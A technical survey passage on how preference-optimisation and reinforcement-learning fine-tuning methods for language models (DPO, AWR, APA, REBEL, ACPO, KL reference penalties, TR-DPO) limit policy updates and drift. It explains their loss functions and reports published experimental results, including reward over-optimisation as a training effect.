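Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the DPO loss by β and subtract a constant so that the loss starts at zero. This doesn't move the minimum, but the weight becomes $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which starts at one half for every β, so the learning rate alone sets the initial step size. With matched learning rates and eight seeds per method, benchmark scores did not differ significantly from those of ordinary DPO. This is expected, because the rescaling only separates two settings that developers could already adjust.

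### Larger margins without better answers

DPO replaces the separate reward model with an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which training can still over-optimise. The margin between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses can keep growing after the answers have stopped improving. The falling probabilities reported in 2024 were an early sign of this, and later experiments measured both the margin and the policy's drift from the reference.

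Kruzhilov trained a policy on UltraFeedback with $\beta = 0.01$ for six epochs. Between the fourth and the sixth, the policy kept drifting from the reference, with the KL divergence rising from 0.71 to 0.81 per token, while the loss on held-out preference pairs barely changed, from 0.522 to 0.521.

A developer cannot detect such drift from the loss, because the loss depends only on the product of β and the margin. Kruzhilov also ran the same training with β doubled and the learning rate halved. From the first epoch on, the held-out losses of the two runs differed by at most 0.005, but the run with the smaller β was about three times as far from the reference. On AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the answers, the runs' length-adjusted win rates were about 14 percentage points apart. In general the losses match only approximately, and on a third dataset, runs paired in the same way had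 held-out losses up to 0.03 apart.

Xu and colleagues found that the margin correlated only weakly (0.13) with accuracy on AIME competition problems. Accuracy was highest at margins of about 10 to 30 and fell at larger margins. In their smoothing experiment, margins differed almost fivefold between runs, but every run ranked between 49% and 52% of pairs correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so those runs may have learned too little for the margin to matter.

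The evidence that extra margin stops helping is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. A decline on competition mathematics does not show how people would rate a policy's everyday answers as its margins grow, and none of these experiments collected such ratings.

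## How do advantage-weighted and regression methods limit updates?

DPO uses only which response in a pair is better. When a reward model or verifier supplies scores, a method can also use how much better a response is, without needing PPO's clipped objective. Weighted-likelihood methods imitate sampled responses and give more weight to those with higher advantages. Regression methods use the advantage to calculate how probable a response should become, then train the policy toward that value with a squared loss.

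### Imitation weighted by advantage

*Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) dates from 2019. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, derive it from the KL-regularised optimum. If the penalty measures divergence from the sampling policy, the best policy $\pi^*$ is $\pi_{\text{old}} \exp(A/\beta)$ divided by a normaliser $Z$. AWR moves the policy toward $\pi^*$ by minimising a KL divergence:

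$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = -\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(x,y)}{\beta}\Big) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big] + \text{const}.$$

AWR then sets $Z$ to 1, which leaves ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own samples, each weighted by $\exp(A/\beta)$. The same derivation works for single tokens, and Zhu and colleagues use the token-level form.

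An advantage of 1 gives a weight of 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. When Zhu and colleagues tried AWR with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss exploded, so they used $\beta = 1$.

A developer can cap the weights or normalise them. With a cap of 20 and $\beta = 0.1$, every response with an advantage above 0.3 gets the same weight, so training no longer favours the best of them. Dividing the weights by their sum makes them total 1, but one sample can still dominate. If one response in a batch of eight has an advantage of 1 and the others have 0, it gets 28% of the total weight at $\beta = 1$ and 99.97% at $\beta = 0.1$.

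All these weights are positive, so AWR trains the model to imitate bad responses too, only less strongly. Bad responses lose probability because better ones gain more. On a fresh batch, subtracting 1 from every weight only changes the baseline, so the expected update stays the same. At $\beta = 1$, this gives effective weights of +1.7 and −0.6 for advantages of +1 and −1. The effective weight on a bad response never falls below −1, while the weight on a good one has no upper limit. PPO has the opposite imbalance, because its weights are unlimited only for bad tokens.

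A sample's weight in AWR does not shrink as the policy learns it. The expected update reaches zero only when the whole distribution matches the target, and many passes over a small batch would concentrate probability on the samples in that batch. The target also changes with each new sampling policy. If the advantages stayed the same, ten exact rounds at $\beta = 1$ would move the policy as far as one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

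### A finite target for the log-ratio

Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), which Zhu and colleagues propose as a replacement for both AWR and PPO, gives each sampled token its own target. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{APA}} = \Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - \frac{A_t}{\beta}\Big)^2,$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning began. With an advantage of 1 and a penalty of 10, the target log-ratio is 0.1, so the token should become $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11, times as probable as it was under the initial model. An advantage of −1 gives a factor of 0.90. The current policy generates the samples, but the ratio always refers back to the initial policy, so the target limits total drift and not just the change within a batch.

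REBEL, introduced by Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, compares two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt. It measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_k$, the policy at the start of the current round:

$$L_{\text{REBEL}} = \Big(\beta m - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2, \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_k(y' \mid x)}.$$

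REBEL's ratios cover whole responses. The unknown normaliser cancels, as it does in DPO, because both responses share a prompt. IPO also uses a squared loss on a margin, but it gives every pair the same target, while REBEL's target grows with the difference in reward. If two emails to the professor score 2 and 0 and $\beta = 10$, REBEL's target is to multiply the better email's probability relative to the worse one's by 1.22.

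If the regression fitted every possible pair of responses exactly, no response's log-probability could change by more than $R/\beta$ in one round, where $R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest reward. The next round starts from the new policy, so this bound does not limit drift over many rounds.

Real regressions have errors, and Gao and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that allows for them. After $T$ rounds, at least one of the policies falls short of a chosen comparison policy by at most a constant times

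$$\sqrt{1/T} + \sqrt{C\epsilon}.$$

The term $\epsilon$ is the regression's average squared error on its training distribution, and $C$ is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the distribution that supplies $y'$. Small per-token differences in probability multiply, so $C$ can be huge for long responses, and the bound is then useful only if $\epsilon$ is tiny.

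### Where the gradient vanishes and where it grows

Differentiating APA's loss gives each token a gradient weight of

$$2\Big(\frac{A_t}{\beta} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{init}}}\Big).$$

This is zero at the target and changes sign beyond it, so a token that has moved too far gets pulled back. Further away, the weight grows in proportion to the distance in log-probability. On the first batch of training the initial and sampling policies are the same, which allows a direct comparison with PPO. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.2$ for PPO and $\beta = 10$ for APA:

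| Ratio | PPO, advantage +1 | APA, advantage +1 | PPO, advantage −1 | APA, advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.4 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | −3.0 | −5 | −3.4 |
| 40 | 0 | −7.2 | −40 | −7.6 |

PPO barely raises the probability of a good token that has become rare, whereas APA raises it strongly. APA gives a bad token at ratio 40 a smaller weight than PPO does, but that weight is still 38 times the one APA gives at ratio 1. The squared loss therefore still has a problem with outliers. Its weights grow with the logarithm of the ratio and, unlike PPO's, are also large for tokens whose probability has collapsed.

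On a fresh batch, though, much of the difference between regression and ordinary reinforcement learning disappears. APA's weight equals $2/\beta$ times $A_t - \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{init}})$, which is the weight in a policy gradient with a KL penalty toward the initial model. REBEL's margin is zero at the start of a round, so its first step is a policy gradient with each response's reward as the baseline for the other. Like PPO's clip, the target for the round can affect an update only after the policy has moved.

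The same reasoning applies to APA, which, like AWR, sets the normaliser $Z$ to 1. Zhu and colleagues justify this by assuming that $A/\beta$ is small. However, they mostly used $\beta = 0.1$, where the target for a token with an advantage of 1 is 22,000 times its starting probability. No token that started above 0.005% can reach that target. The missing $\log Z$ does no harm on average with fresh samples, because it acts only as a baseline, but it can bias the update with old samples. Zhu and colleagues also report that the loss fell very slowly at their learning rate, which suggests that the policy rarely got close to its targets.

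### Results with learned reward models

Zhu and colleagues compared APA, AWR and PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The policies were Pythia models with 125 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters, and a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences scored their responses. They trained only the last two layers of each policy and used three seeds. APA reached the highest reward at every size. Its KL divergence from the initial model was similar to or lower than that of the other methods, except at 6 billion parameters, where PPO's was slightly lower. For the two smaller models, PPO's reward declined partway through training.

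Zhu and colleagues attribute that decline to PPO's adaptive KL penalty, which came to outweigh the reward once the policy had drifted far, so the decline provides little evidence about clipping. In a single-seed test on the smallest model, PPO without the penalty reached a higher reward than APA, but with a much larger KL divergence.

They also trained LLaMA-7B on questions from StackExchange, using a reward model based on users' votes, and tuned APA, PPO and AWR to reach similar KL divergences. APA's reward rose faster than PPO's and ended higher, and GPT-4 rated its answers better. AWR was unstable at every setting they tried. APA was also unstable on Dolly, another 7-billion-parameter model, until they raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1. APA also did badly when trained on a fixed set of responses instead of new ones. They attribute this to the mismatch between those responses and what the current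 policy would write, and the missing normaliser may have contributed.

Gao and colleagues give more precise figures for REBEL. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using learned reward models of the same size as the policies. GPT-4 compared 600 summaries with ones written by people. The figures are means over three seeds, and KL is the divergence from the supervised model that training started from:

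| Size | Method | Win rate | Reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.7% | 0.10 | 29.6 |
| 1.4B | Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 1.73 | 29.7 |
| 1.4B | PPO | 51.7% | 1.74 | 29.3 |
| 1.4B | REBEL | 55.1% | 1.84 | 32.6 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| 2.8B | Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| 2.8B | PPO | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| 2.8B | REBEL | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 |

REBEL had a higher win rate than PPO, but it also drifted 11% further on the smaller model and 7% further on the larger one, so these results don't show that it wins more often for the same amount of drift. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL's win rate of 78.1% was not clearly different from the 77.6% for PPO and 77.9% for RLOO in results taken from other papers.

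Iterative DPO is the most informative baseline because it keeps REBEL's procedure and replaces only the squared loss. It uses the two reward scores only to label the better response, then applies DPO's loss. REBEL's win rate was 7 to 8 points higher at both sizes, which is good evidence that how much the rewards differ is useful information.

Gao and colleagues compared DPO with REBEL on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They generated five responses per prompt, scored them with a learned reward model and trained on the best and worst. DPO and the first round of REBEL used the same data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate was 44.9% for DPO and 48.3% for REBEL. Two more rounds raised REBEL's win rate to 49.7%, but its score on the harder benchmark Arena-Hard fell from 34.5 to 30.0, even though each round had a finite target. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting.

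The REBEL paper also reports that REBEL beats APA in general chat, based on a comparison with Starling-LM-7B-alpha, a released model trained with APA. With the same base model and reward model, REBEL scored 8.06 on MT-Bench against Starling's 7.43, and its length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 17.3% against 14.7%. Starling had the higher unadjusted win rate, 14.2% to 12.8%. APA was not retrained for this comparison, so differences in training settings could account for some of these gaps.

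### Clipping the ratio times the advantage

PPO's clip ignores the size of the advantage, although the gradient weight is the ratio multiplied by it. Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, propose Advantage Clipped Policy Optimization (ACPO), which clips this product:

$$L_{\text{ACPO}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{clip}(\rho_t A_t,\, -\alpha,\, \alpha)\big].$$

ACPO removes a token's gradient when the product of its ratio and advantage falls outside the interval, rather than shrinking a large advantage to the limit as the name suggests. With $\alpha = 3$, a token with an advantage of 1 loses its gradient above a ratio of 3, and a token with an advantage of 0.1 loses it above a ratio of 30. A token with an advantage of 4 contributes nothing even at a ratio of 1, so this clip can act on the first step of a fresh batch, when PPO's cannot. It also applies to bad tokens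 whose probability has risen, whereas PPO does not limit their weight. But it does not stop a bad token's probability from falling, and the probability of a good token with a small advantage can still rise a long way.

Huang and colleagues prove that ACPO's gradient has a mean squared size no larger than PPO's if both rules keep the same share of tokens and the average squared size of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ doesn't depend on the ratio or the advantage. The bound follows almost directly from discarding the largest weights, and it doesn't show whether the discarded tokens were useful. Their convergence proof applies to a related algorithm that, unlike ACPO, rescales all the advantages at a given point in the text together and keeps a KL penalty.

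They added the clip to PPO and GRPO and trained four models on about 17,400 mathematics problems with a verifier. The figures are average accuracies in percent over four benchmarks, weighted by the number of problems:

| Model | PPO | PPO with ACPO | GRPO | GRPO with ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.4 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.3 | 59.7 | 60.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.7 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
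| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 71.4 |

ACPO improved all eight scores, with larger gains for PPO than for GRPO. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's advantages, which vary from token to token. GRPO's group normalisation is another likely reason, because it already caps the advantage and so leaves fewer extreme values for the new clip to remove. For each run, Huang and colleagues report the checkpoint that scored highest on these same benchmarks. This inflates every method's scores and hides any later collapse, so the scores are better evidence of peak accuracy than of stability. The learning curves do show one difference in stability, on Qwen3-1.7B, where PPO's accuracy declined after 20 steps while the version with ACPO kept improving.

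### Do non-saturating gradients help?

PPO's clip and DPO's loss both reduce a sample's gradient once the policy has learned it. Wang (2026), in *Orthogonalized Policy Optimization*, argues that this makes training level off too early, and proposes a quadratic penalty instead. The practical loss for a response is

$$-\omega\,\Delta + \frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2, \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}.$$

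The weight $\omega$ grows exponentially with the advantage, as in AWR, and also depends on the response's probability. Wang describes standardising these weights within each batch, which makes below-average weights negative. The gradient weight is $\omega - \mu\Delta$, so updates pull $\Delta$ toward a finite target, $\omega/\mu$, with a strength that grows linearly with the distance from it.

*Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization* (Wang, 2026) introduces a group-based version that drops the exponential and penalises the ratio's distance from 1 directly. Its objective, $\rho A - \frac{\mu}{2}(\rho - 1)^2$, peaks at $\rho = 1 + A/\mu$. CFPO has nearly the same formula, but its target ratio is always $1 \pm \varepsilon$, while this one varies with the size of the advantage. With $\mu = 0.5$, as in the experiments, an advantage of 0.5 gives a target ratio of 2, which means doubling the response's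 probability. An advantage below −0.5 gives a negative target, so in practice the policy can only push that response's probability toward zero.

The claim that the gradient never saturates holds for the derivative with respect to $\rho$. Training changes the parameters, however, and the weight on $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ has an extra factor of $\rho$:

$$\rho\,\big(A - \mu(\rho - 1)\big).$$

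A good response with an advantage of 0.5 whose ratio has fallen to 0.01 therefore gets a weight of only about 0.01. The logarithmic version of the loss avoids this weakness, which PPO shares.

Both versions and three clipped methods trained Qwen3-1.7B on a small set of mathematics problems with a verifier. The test was 100 harder problems. In a separate run on the full training set, Wang compared the methods' average reward over the last 20 steps:

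| Method | Reward, full training set | Gradient norm, small set | Accuracy on harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.686 | 0.67 | 44% |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.21 | 44% |
| GSPO | 0.713 | 0.62 | 48% |
| Orthogonalised | 0.756 | 1.28 | 48% |
| Group version | – | 1.03 | 47% |

The orthogonalised method fitted the training problems better than GSPO, which clips and had half the gradient norm, but the two tied on the test. A four-point difference on 100 problems is well within chance. The orthogonalised method's accuracy fell from 50% to 44% and then rose to 48% during the run, a wider range than the gap between the methods. A large gradient norm is not by itself evidence of faster learning, because it depends on the scale of the loss, and AdamW largely cancels that scale.

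### When the advantage is wrong

Errors in the size of an advantage affect these methods more than they affect PPO. PPO stops raising a token's probability at a ratio of 1.2 whether the advantage is 1 or 2, so doubling the estimate by mistake changes how fast the policy moves but not where the clip takes effect. In APA with $\beta = 10$, the same mistake moves the target from 1.11 to 1.22 times the initial probability. The effect grows as $\beta$ shrinks, so overestimating an advantage by 0.5 multiplies the target by 1.05 at $\beta = 10$ and by about 150 at $\beta = 0.1$.

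Random errors cancel in regression if the policy sees enough similar examples, because a squared loss has its minimum at the average of the targets. They don't cancel in exponential weighting, because an overestimate adds more weight than an equally large underestimate removes. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, they multiply the average weight by 1.13 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 270,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. At the lower $\beta$, AWR mostly imitates the tokens whose advantages it has overestimated.

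REBEL has no value model, so it avoids the errors one would introduce, but it relies on the reward model's scores. If the reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, this does no harm, because REBEL uses only the difference between two answers' scores. If it overrates long answers, the error remains in the difference, and each round trains the policy to make longer answers more probable than they were after the previous round.

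## How do reference penalties limit total drift?

Training regularly updates the policy that REBEL's targets and PPO's clip are defined against, so neither depends on how far the policy has moved in total. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy grows as the policy gets further from that reference.

### How small steps add up

Even if a clip strictly held every token's ratio within 0.0001 of 1, an interval two thousand times narrower than PPO's usual one, a 50-token summary could still become 0.5% more probable with each batch. After a thousand such increases, it would be about 148 times as probable as at the start.

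In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model learned from human preferences. Without a reference penalty, the 2.8-billion-parameter model kept drifting and eventually over-optimised the reward, even with a clipping range as tight as 0.0001. With a reference penalty, the divergence between successive policies stayed bounded, even when the penalty was so weak that the policy eventually over-optimised. Small steps therefore did not prevent over-optimisation.

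PPO's alternative to the clip, a KL penalty toward the sampling policy, has the same gap.

### In the reward or in the loss

A developer can subtract the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, as PPO implementations usually do, or add it to the loss as a separate term, as GRPO does. If the penalty is in the reward, whitening rescales it along with the reward, and when clipping removes a token's gradient, it also removes the penalty's pull toward the reference for that token. A penalty in the loss still acts on clipped tokens.

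Whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss also determines which tokens it affects. Suppose the policy opens its email to the professor with a joke. The reference policy might well open the same way, but would rarely continue as the policy does. If the penalty is in the reward, the advantage of the opening can include the penalties on later tokens, so training discourages the opening too. If the penalty is in the loss, each token's term depends only on the probabilities at that position, so the penalties on later tokens don't discourage the opening.

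### Three ways to estimate the divergence

Computing the divergence exactly requires the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary under both policies. Most implementations estimate it from the sampled token alone. Let $h$ be the logarithm of that token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference. Practitioners call the three common estimators k1, k2 and k3. When one of them is in the loss, the penalty adds $-\beta$ times the following factor to the token's gradient weight:

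| Estimator | Formula | Factor | Token 10 times as probable as under the reference | Token a tenth as probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $h$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| k2 | $h^2/2$ | $h$ | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| k3 | $e^{-h} - 1 + h$ | $1 - e^{-h}$ | 0.9 | −9 |

A positive factor lowers the token's probability and a negative one raises it.

The average of k1 over the policy's own samples is exactly the KL divergence. But a k1 penalty in the loss adds noise without limiting drift, because its gradient pushes every sampled token down equally, which averages to zero on fresh samples. In the reward, k1 works as intended, because there it is a number that multiplies the gradient.

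k2 has the opposite properties. Its average is not the KL divergence, but its expected gradient is the correct one for a single token choice.

GRPO's original loss uses k3. Its average is also the KL divergence, and unlike k1 it is never negative, which makes it less noisy. But its expected gradient is that of the divergence with the two policies swapped, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which penalises the policy much more for abandoning tokens the reference would use than for adopting tokens the reference would avoid. However common a token becomes, k3 pushes it down with a weight of at most β. If a token becomes a thousand times rarer than under the reference, k3 pushes it up with a weight of 999β, but only when the policy samples that token, which is now unlikely.

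### What a given β allows

The optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective multiplies the reference policy's odds of one response over another by $\exp(d/\beta)$, where $d$ is the first response's reward minus the second's. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $d = 1$, this factor is $\exp(20)$, or about 490 million.

So the penalty need not keep the policy anywhere near the reference. Suppose the reference policy gives one answer a probability of one in a million, and that answer scores 1 point more than all the others. At the optimum, the policy gives it 99.8%. The KL divergence from the reference is then about 13.8, which costs 0.69 in penalty and gains almost a full point of reward. In general, the optimum has to score at least as well as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero, so

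$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r].$$

If training can gain at most 1 point of reward, the divergence at the optimum is at most 20, which is a very loose limit.

These figures assume the intended divergence. The gradient of k3 swaps its arguments, which changes the optimum substantially. If the reference policy gives two answers 50% each and their rewards differ by 1, the intended penalty at $\beta = 0.05$ leaves the worse answer with a probability of about 1 in 490 million, while the swapped penalty leaves it with 2.4%. Two developers who both report "a KL penalty of 0.05" may therefore be training toward very different policies.

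Some implementations set a target for the divergence instead of a fixed β. A common rule updates β after each batch:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\Big(1 + 0.1 \cdot \text{clip}\Big(\frac{D - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\Big)\Big),$$

where $D$ is the measured divergence from the reference. β can change by at most 2% per batch, so doubling it takes 35 batches, and a policy that drifts quickly can overshoot the target for a while. The penalty can also grow until it outweighs the reward, which is how Zhu and colleagues explained the falling reward in their PPO runs.

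Choosing the target is also difficult. In Çağatan and Akgün's runs without a reference penalty, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had already over-optimised severely at divergences that the 1-billion-parameter model reached without immediate harm.

### Over-optimisation with and without a penalty

Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the reference policy. They subtracted $\beta \log \pi_\theta$ divided by the response length from the reward, instead of $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Both versions used RLOO, the same learned reward model and the same code. GPT-4o-mini compared the summaries with reference summaries from the dataset.

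With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the entropy bonus led to rapid over-optimisation at all three model sizes. At $10^{-7}$ the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the bonus was not what stabilised the smallest, which did about as well without it. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised with every bonus coefficient, even at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-8}$, and never beat the supervised model it started from. With a reference penalty, the same model trained stably at $10^{-6}$, which is twenty times higher.

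The formulas suggest why. When the policy makes a response much more probable than it was under the reference, the KL term lowers that response's reward, which pushes its probability back down. The entropy term raises the reward of any response that becomes less probable, regardless of how far the policy has drifted from the reference. Çağatan and Akgün tested this by reversing the sign of the entropy bonus. This prevented over-optimisation at 1 billion parameters but not at 2.8 billion, so the entropy term explains only part of the problem. Oddly, the middle-sized model was the least stable, but this result is hard to interpret because all runs used a single seed.

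They also show that SimPO is the offline counterpart of this entropy objective, with a length correction and a target margin added. They suggest that SimPO works because its fixed dataset and margin take the place of a reference. That may explain its good benchmark scores, but SimPO doesn't necessarily stay near its starting point. In Xu and colleagues' runs on mathematics pairs, its divergence grew far more than DPO's.

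Many recent training runs nevertheless have no reference penalty. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and the Olmo models as examples. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero take their rewards from verifiers, which are programs that check the final answer. Verifiers are harder to exploit than learned reward models, so one of the main reasons for a penalty is weaker in these runs. A penalty can still help with a verifier, though. In the Countdown experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a strong enough penalty stabilised training that otherwise collapsed.

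### What happens when the reference is renewed

A fixed reference can also hold training back. Huang and colleagues cite ProRL, a long training run on checkable tasks, whose developers found that the penalty could come to dominate the loss and slow learning. The developers periodically replaced the reference with the current policy. Each replacement resets the divergence to zero, and the penalty no longer pulls the policy toward the original model.

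For exact updates one can calculate how much restraint this removes. Start from $\pi_0$ and let each round find the optimum for penalty β, with the previous policy as the reference:

$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_k(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Each round multiplies by the same exponential factor. After five rounds,

$$\pi_5(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{5\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/5}\Big),$$

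which is the optimum of a single update with penalty $\beta/5$ and the original reference. In the example with the professor, where the rewards were 2 and 0, five rounds with $\beta = 5$ take the polite email from 20% to 27%, 36%, 45%, 55% and 65%. A single update with $\beta = 1$ also gives 65%. With a fixed reference, the second to fifth rounds would have changed nothing.

After the reference has been renewed for $n$ rounds, the effective penalty is $\beta/n$, so renewing it indefinitely removes the limit on total drift. A developer who reports a large β and frequent renewals may therefore be allowing more drift than one who reports a small β and a fixed reference. If the reference is renewed with every batch, the penalty pulls the policy toward the one that sampled the batch.

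### TR-DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied renewal to training on fixed pairs. Their method, TR-DPO, comes in two versions. Hard renewal copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. Soft renewal averages the parameters after every step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

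The name "soft" is misleading at these settings because the reference changes quickly. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the original parameters make up only 1% of the reference after five steps, and the reference trails the policy by less than one step on average. Hard renewal with $\tau = 512$ keeps an old reference for much longer.

Renewal also undoes the saturation of DPO's loss. A pair's margin is zero right after a hard renewal, so its gradient weight returns to β/2 however well the policy already ranks the pair. Under soft renewal with a large α, the margin stays near zero and the weight hardly falls. IPO's target moves with each renewal too. If the target margin is 5, the policy can gain another 5 after each renewal, so the margin measured from the original model no longer has a finite limit.

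Gorbatovski and colleagues see this as an advantage. They argue that once DPO starts to lower the probability of both responses in a pair, its flattening loss makes the decline hard to reverse, and that renewing the reference restores the curvature. In a small artificial problem with 100 random seeds, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the training data, while TR-DPO reduced the probability of those sequences and raised that of the preferred ones.

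They then trained Pythia models on two sets of human preferences, and GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with ordinary DPO on 500 test prompts. The table gives TR-DPO's wins and losses in percent, with the rest being ties:

| Model | Renewal | Anthropic-HH dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | soft, α = 0.6 | 42.4 to 32.4 | 46.4 to 41.8 |
| 2.8B | hard, τ = 512 | 39.8 to 36.8 | 47.4 to 42.0 |
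| 6.9B | soft, α = 0.6 | 35.0 to 40.6 | 40.0 to 47.8 |
| 6.9B | hard, τ = 512 | 39.6 to 37.4 | 49.4 to 41.0 |
| 12B | soft, α = 0.6 | 40.0 to 36.0 | 43.8 to 45.0 |
| 12B | hard, τ = 512 | 39.4 to 34.2 | 42.0 to 45.6 |

The results are mixed. Soft renewal did worse than ordinary DPO on both tasks at 6.9 billion parameters, and both versions of renewal did worse on summaries at 12 billion.

The gains were larger on Llama-3 models with 8 billion parameters. The base model trained on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from another model. For the instruction-tuned model, the pairs were its own best and worst responses according to a learned ranking model. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, again with GPT-4 as judge. KTO is a related method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad:

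| Method | Base: fixed | Base: soft | Base: hard | Instruct: fixed | Instruct: soft | Instruct: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

These runs used $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\tau = 32$. The scores for the fixed reference come from an earlier paper whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues reproduced, so small differences mean little. IPO gained the most on the base model, which fits the idea that its fixed target had been limiting it.

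If renewal only lowered the effective β, ordinary DPO with a smaller β should do just as well. To test this, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia at several values of β, with and without renewal, and plotted answer quality against divergence from the supervised model. GPT-4 scored the answers to 150 provocative prompts. The methods did about equally well at small divergences, but at larger ones the quality of ordinary DPO declined earlier, while TR-DPO reached a higher peak. This result is plausible because renewal is equivalent to a smaller β only for exact updates with a fixed reward, and DPO on a finite set of pairs is far from that. TR-DPO's best answers came from policies that had moved further from the supervised model, so renewal made drift less harmful in these tests but did not reduce it.

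*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) also allows the reference to be a slowly updated moving average of the policy. With $\alpha = 0.01$, for example, such a reference trails the policy by about a hundred steps. The method also rewards well-structured reasoning and gives uncertain pairs less weight, so its gains over DPO cannot be attributed to the average alone.

### Coverage collapse and reference resets

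Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for renewing the reference that is unrelated to over-optimisation. Training on sampled responses can reinforce an answer only if the policy still produces it, and plain policy-gradient training can make the best answer rarer before making it common.

A gradient step can raise the average reward while making the best answer less likely. For example, a policy might give probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10% to three answers with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, so the average reward is 0.82. The gradient for an answer's logit is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.018 for the best answer and 0.064 for the second-best, which has a larger gradient because it is more common. One exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes the probabilities to 9.7%, 81.5% and 8.8%.

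The theory measures *coverage* by the average number of attempts the policy needs to produce a best response. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems the starting model needs at most six attempts, but the policy later needs exponentially many. Training to within ε of the highest reward then takes a number of steps that grows at least exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. They call this *coverage collapse*. The proof uses exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, so neither sampling noise nor parameter sharing causes the collapse. It describes a constructed worst case and doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

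A penalty for moving away from the original model does not help in this example. Its coefficient β must be at most of the order of ε, because with a larger β even the optimal policy would fall short of the goal. A penalty this weak pulls the policy back strongly only after the probability of the best response has fallen close to zero.

Resetting the reference makes a strong penalty possible, because later rounds make up for the small progress of each one. If every round came close enough to its exact optimum, the shortfall in reward after $T$ rounds would be at most

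$$\frac{\beta \log(2C)}{T},$$

where $C$ is the coverage of the starting model. For most prompts, every policy along the way would also be at least half as likely as the starting model to give a best response.

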